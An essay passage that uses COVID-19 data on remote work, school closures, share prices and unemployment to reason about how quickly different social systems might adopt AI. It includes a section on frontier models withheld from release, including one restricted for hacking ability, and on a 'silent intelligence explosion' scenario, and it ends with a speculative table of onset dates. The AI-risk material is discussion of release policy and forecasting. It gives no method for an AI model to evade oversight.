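The COVID-19 pandemic changed several social systems at once in the spring of 2020. *The Evolution of Work from Home* (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2023) traces the rise and partial fall of home working in the United States, and *SWAA September 2026 Updates* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) updates the figures. The United Nations counted the learners affected when schools and universities closed, the GCED Clearinghouse gives the number for August 2020, and UNESCO's *Lifelong Learning* describes the situation a year after the closures began. Fortune (2020) reports how share prices moved, and WABE's *The Big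 Comeback* compares them with unemployment.

| What changed | Before | At the extreme | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| US paid days worked at home | 7.2% in 2019 | 61.5% in 2020 | 28.1% in mid-2023, about 26% in July 2026 |
| Learners affected by closures | None | Nearly 1.6 billion, 94% of the world's students | 1 billion in August 2020; two-thirds of students still affected, at least partly, in March 2021 |
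| US share prices (S&P 500) | Record on 19 February | Down 34% by 23 March | New record on 18 August |
| US unemployment | 3.5% in February | 14.7% in April | 10.2% in July 2020, back to 3.5% in July 2022 |
| Extra weekly US unemployment benefit | None | $600 from late March | Lapsed in July, returned at $300 in December, ended in September 2021 |

These changes started within about six weeks of one another but lasted for different lengths of time. Share prices recovered in six months, but one worker in ten was still unemployed then, and unemployment took about two more years to return to its old level. About a third of the initial increase in home working has lasted, which Barrero and colleagues equate to almost forty years of growth at the old pace.

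The change could happen quickly partly because much of it consisted of stopping things. Officials can close a school with one order but need years to build a good online one. SIEPR's *How working from home works out* reports that in an American survey that spring, 42% of the labour force worked from home full time and 33% were not working.

The tools for home working were also ready. In 2000, video-meeting services such as Zoom and file-sharing services such as Dropbox did not exist, and hardly any American adults had broadband at home. By 2018, more than 70% had it. The 2020 jump in home working depended on the ordinary spread of these tools over two decades, and it came when an emergency removed the remaining obstacles, such as managers' doubts.

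Barrero and colleagues attribute part of the lasting change to everybody experimenting together. A firm that sent its staff home in 2018 would have learned little about dealing with suppliers and customers who were also at home. In 2020 firms, suppliers and customers all had to try it, and many workers got more done than they had expected. This is the best evidence here that connections can spread a change. When a common shock prepares several systems together, their chances of being ready are no longer independent, and the long wait in the hospital example disappears.

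Even then, remote work spread unevenly. In 2023, full-time employees in the American information sector worked at home 2.6 days a week, compared with 0.65 days for those in hotels and restaurants. An AI emergency, such as a cyberattack that forced every bank and ministry to replace its software, might also make organisations start changing at the same time. Without such an emergency, each organisation will mostly adopt AI when it suits its own budget and rules.

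### Models that stay inside the laboratory

Organisations can adopt only the models that companies let them use. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a leap in its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. On 9 June Anthropic launched a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Security teams at the selected organisations therefore had access to this class of model about two months before schools, ministries and most firms.

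The gap could become much longer. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees no longer believed the two companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

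Models kept for internal use would widen the gap between systems. AI companies could use them to improve the next models, while a teacher or tax inspector went on using last year's. Sarma and colleagues distinguish what AI can do, where people deploy it and how far it transforms society. A model that nobody outside the company can use directly affects only what AI can do. Suppose the length of task that AI can complete doubles every six months and a company releases nothing for two years. Its researchers would adapt to four doublings one at a time, while everyone else would see no change and then a sixteenfold jump if the company released its latest model.

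*The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, describes an extreme version, the "silent intelligence explosion", in which AI has modest effects on the world until a breakthrough suddenly produces superintelligence. Governments and courts would then be much as they are now when superintelligence arrived. Forethought compares this with a "turbocharged economy", where many industries change before AI starts improving itself quickly, and with a path on which AI first changes how people find information and make decisions. Forethought doubts that the silent path deserves most of the attention, because AI systems already seem close to being able to transform other things first. The figures on AI use and hiring support that view, since AI is already in use outside the laboratory. But restricting the release of AI systems would make the silent path more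 likely.

Competition and the need for money limit how long a company could keep its best models to itself. Rivals, including developers whose models anyone can download, may release something similar. The company also has to pay for computing, and customers won't pay for a model they can't use. Investors or a government might pay instead, and a government that paid would probably want access. Intelligence agencies could then be among the first users outside the company, well ahead of the departments that run schools and pay benefits.

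### A likely order

The table lists the systems in the rough order in which they would start to change. Entries in italics are inferences from the evidence on each system, and the rest describe changes or limits that people can already observe.

| System | Likely onset | Main speed limit | Depends most on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research and mathematics | Under way | Computing and experiments; in mathematics, human understanding | Investors, chip-makers, electricity |
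| Finance | Under way in share prices and borrowing | Very little for prices; *contracts and regulation for the rest* | Profits people expect elsewhere |
| Office work | Under way in some hiring | Reorganising firms | Access to models, *law on who is liable* |
| Schools | Under way in homework and exams; *2030s for the purpose of schooling* | Pupils' time and effort, turnover of teachers | Taxes, law, employers' demand for skills |
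| Laboratory science and medicine | *Late 2020s for whole research programmes* | Experiments and trials on people | Regulators, patients, equipment |
| Government offices | *Around 2030; mostly separate tools so far* | Appeals, budgets, public consent | Law, tax revenue, trained officials |
| Physical work | *Early 2030s, if capable robots arrive around 2030* | Building robots, power stations and factories | Research, finance, planning permission |
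| Lawmaking | *Uncertain; sooner after a crisis* | Elections, hearings and other deliberate delays | Voters, courts, expert advice |

The dates in italics could easily be wrong by five years, and some rows could change places. Forethought points out that the order depends partly on where people invest and how much resistance they meet, so governments and companies can alter it. A ministry could bring forward the changes in medicine by paying for faster clinical trials. If developers kept their models for internal use, office work and government would change later, but AI research might stay on schedule. A serious accident could move lawmaking from the bottom of the table to near the top within weeks, as the virus did.

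Investment could also start to fall, as it did in the 1840s. Research budgets might then shrink within months, while schools kept teaching the curriculum they had already planned.
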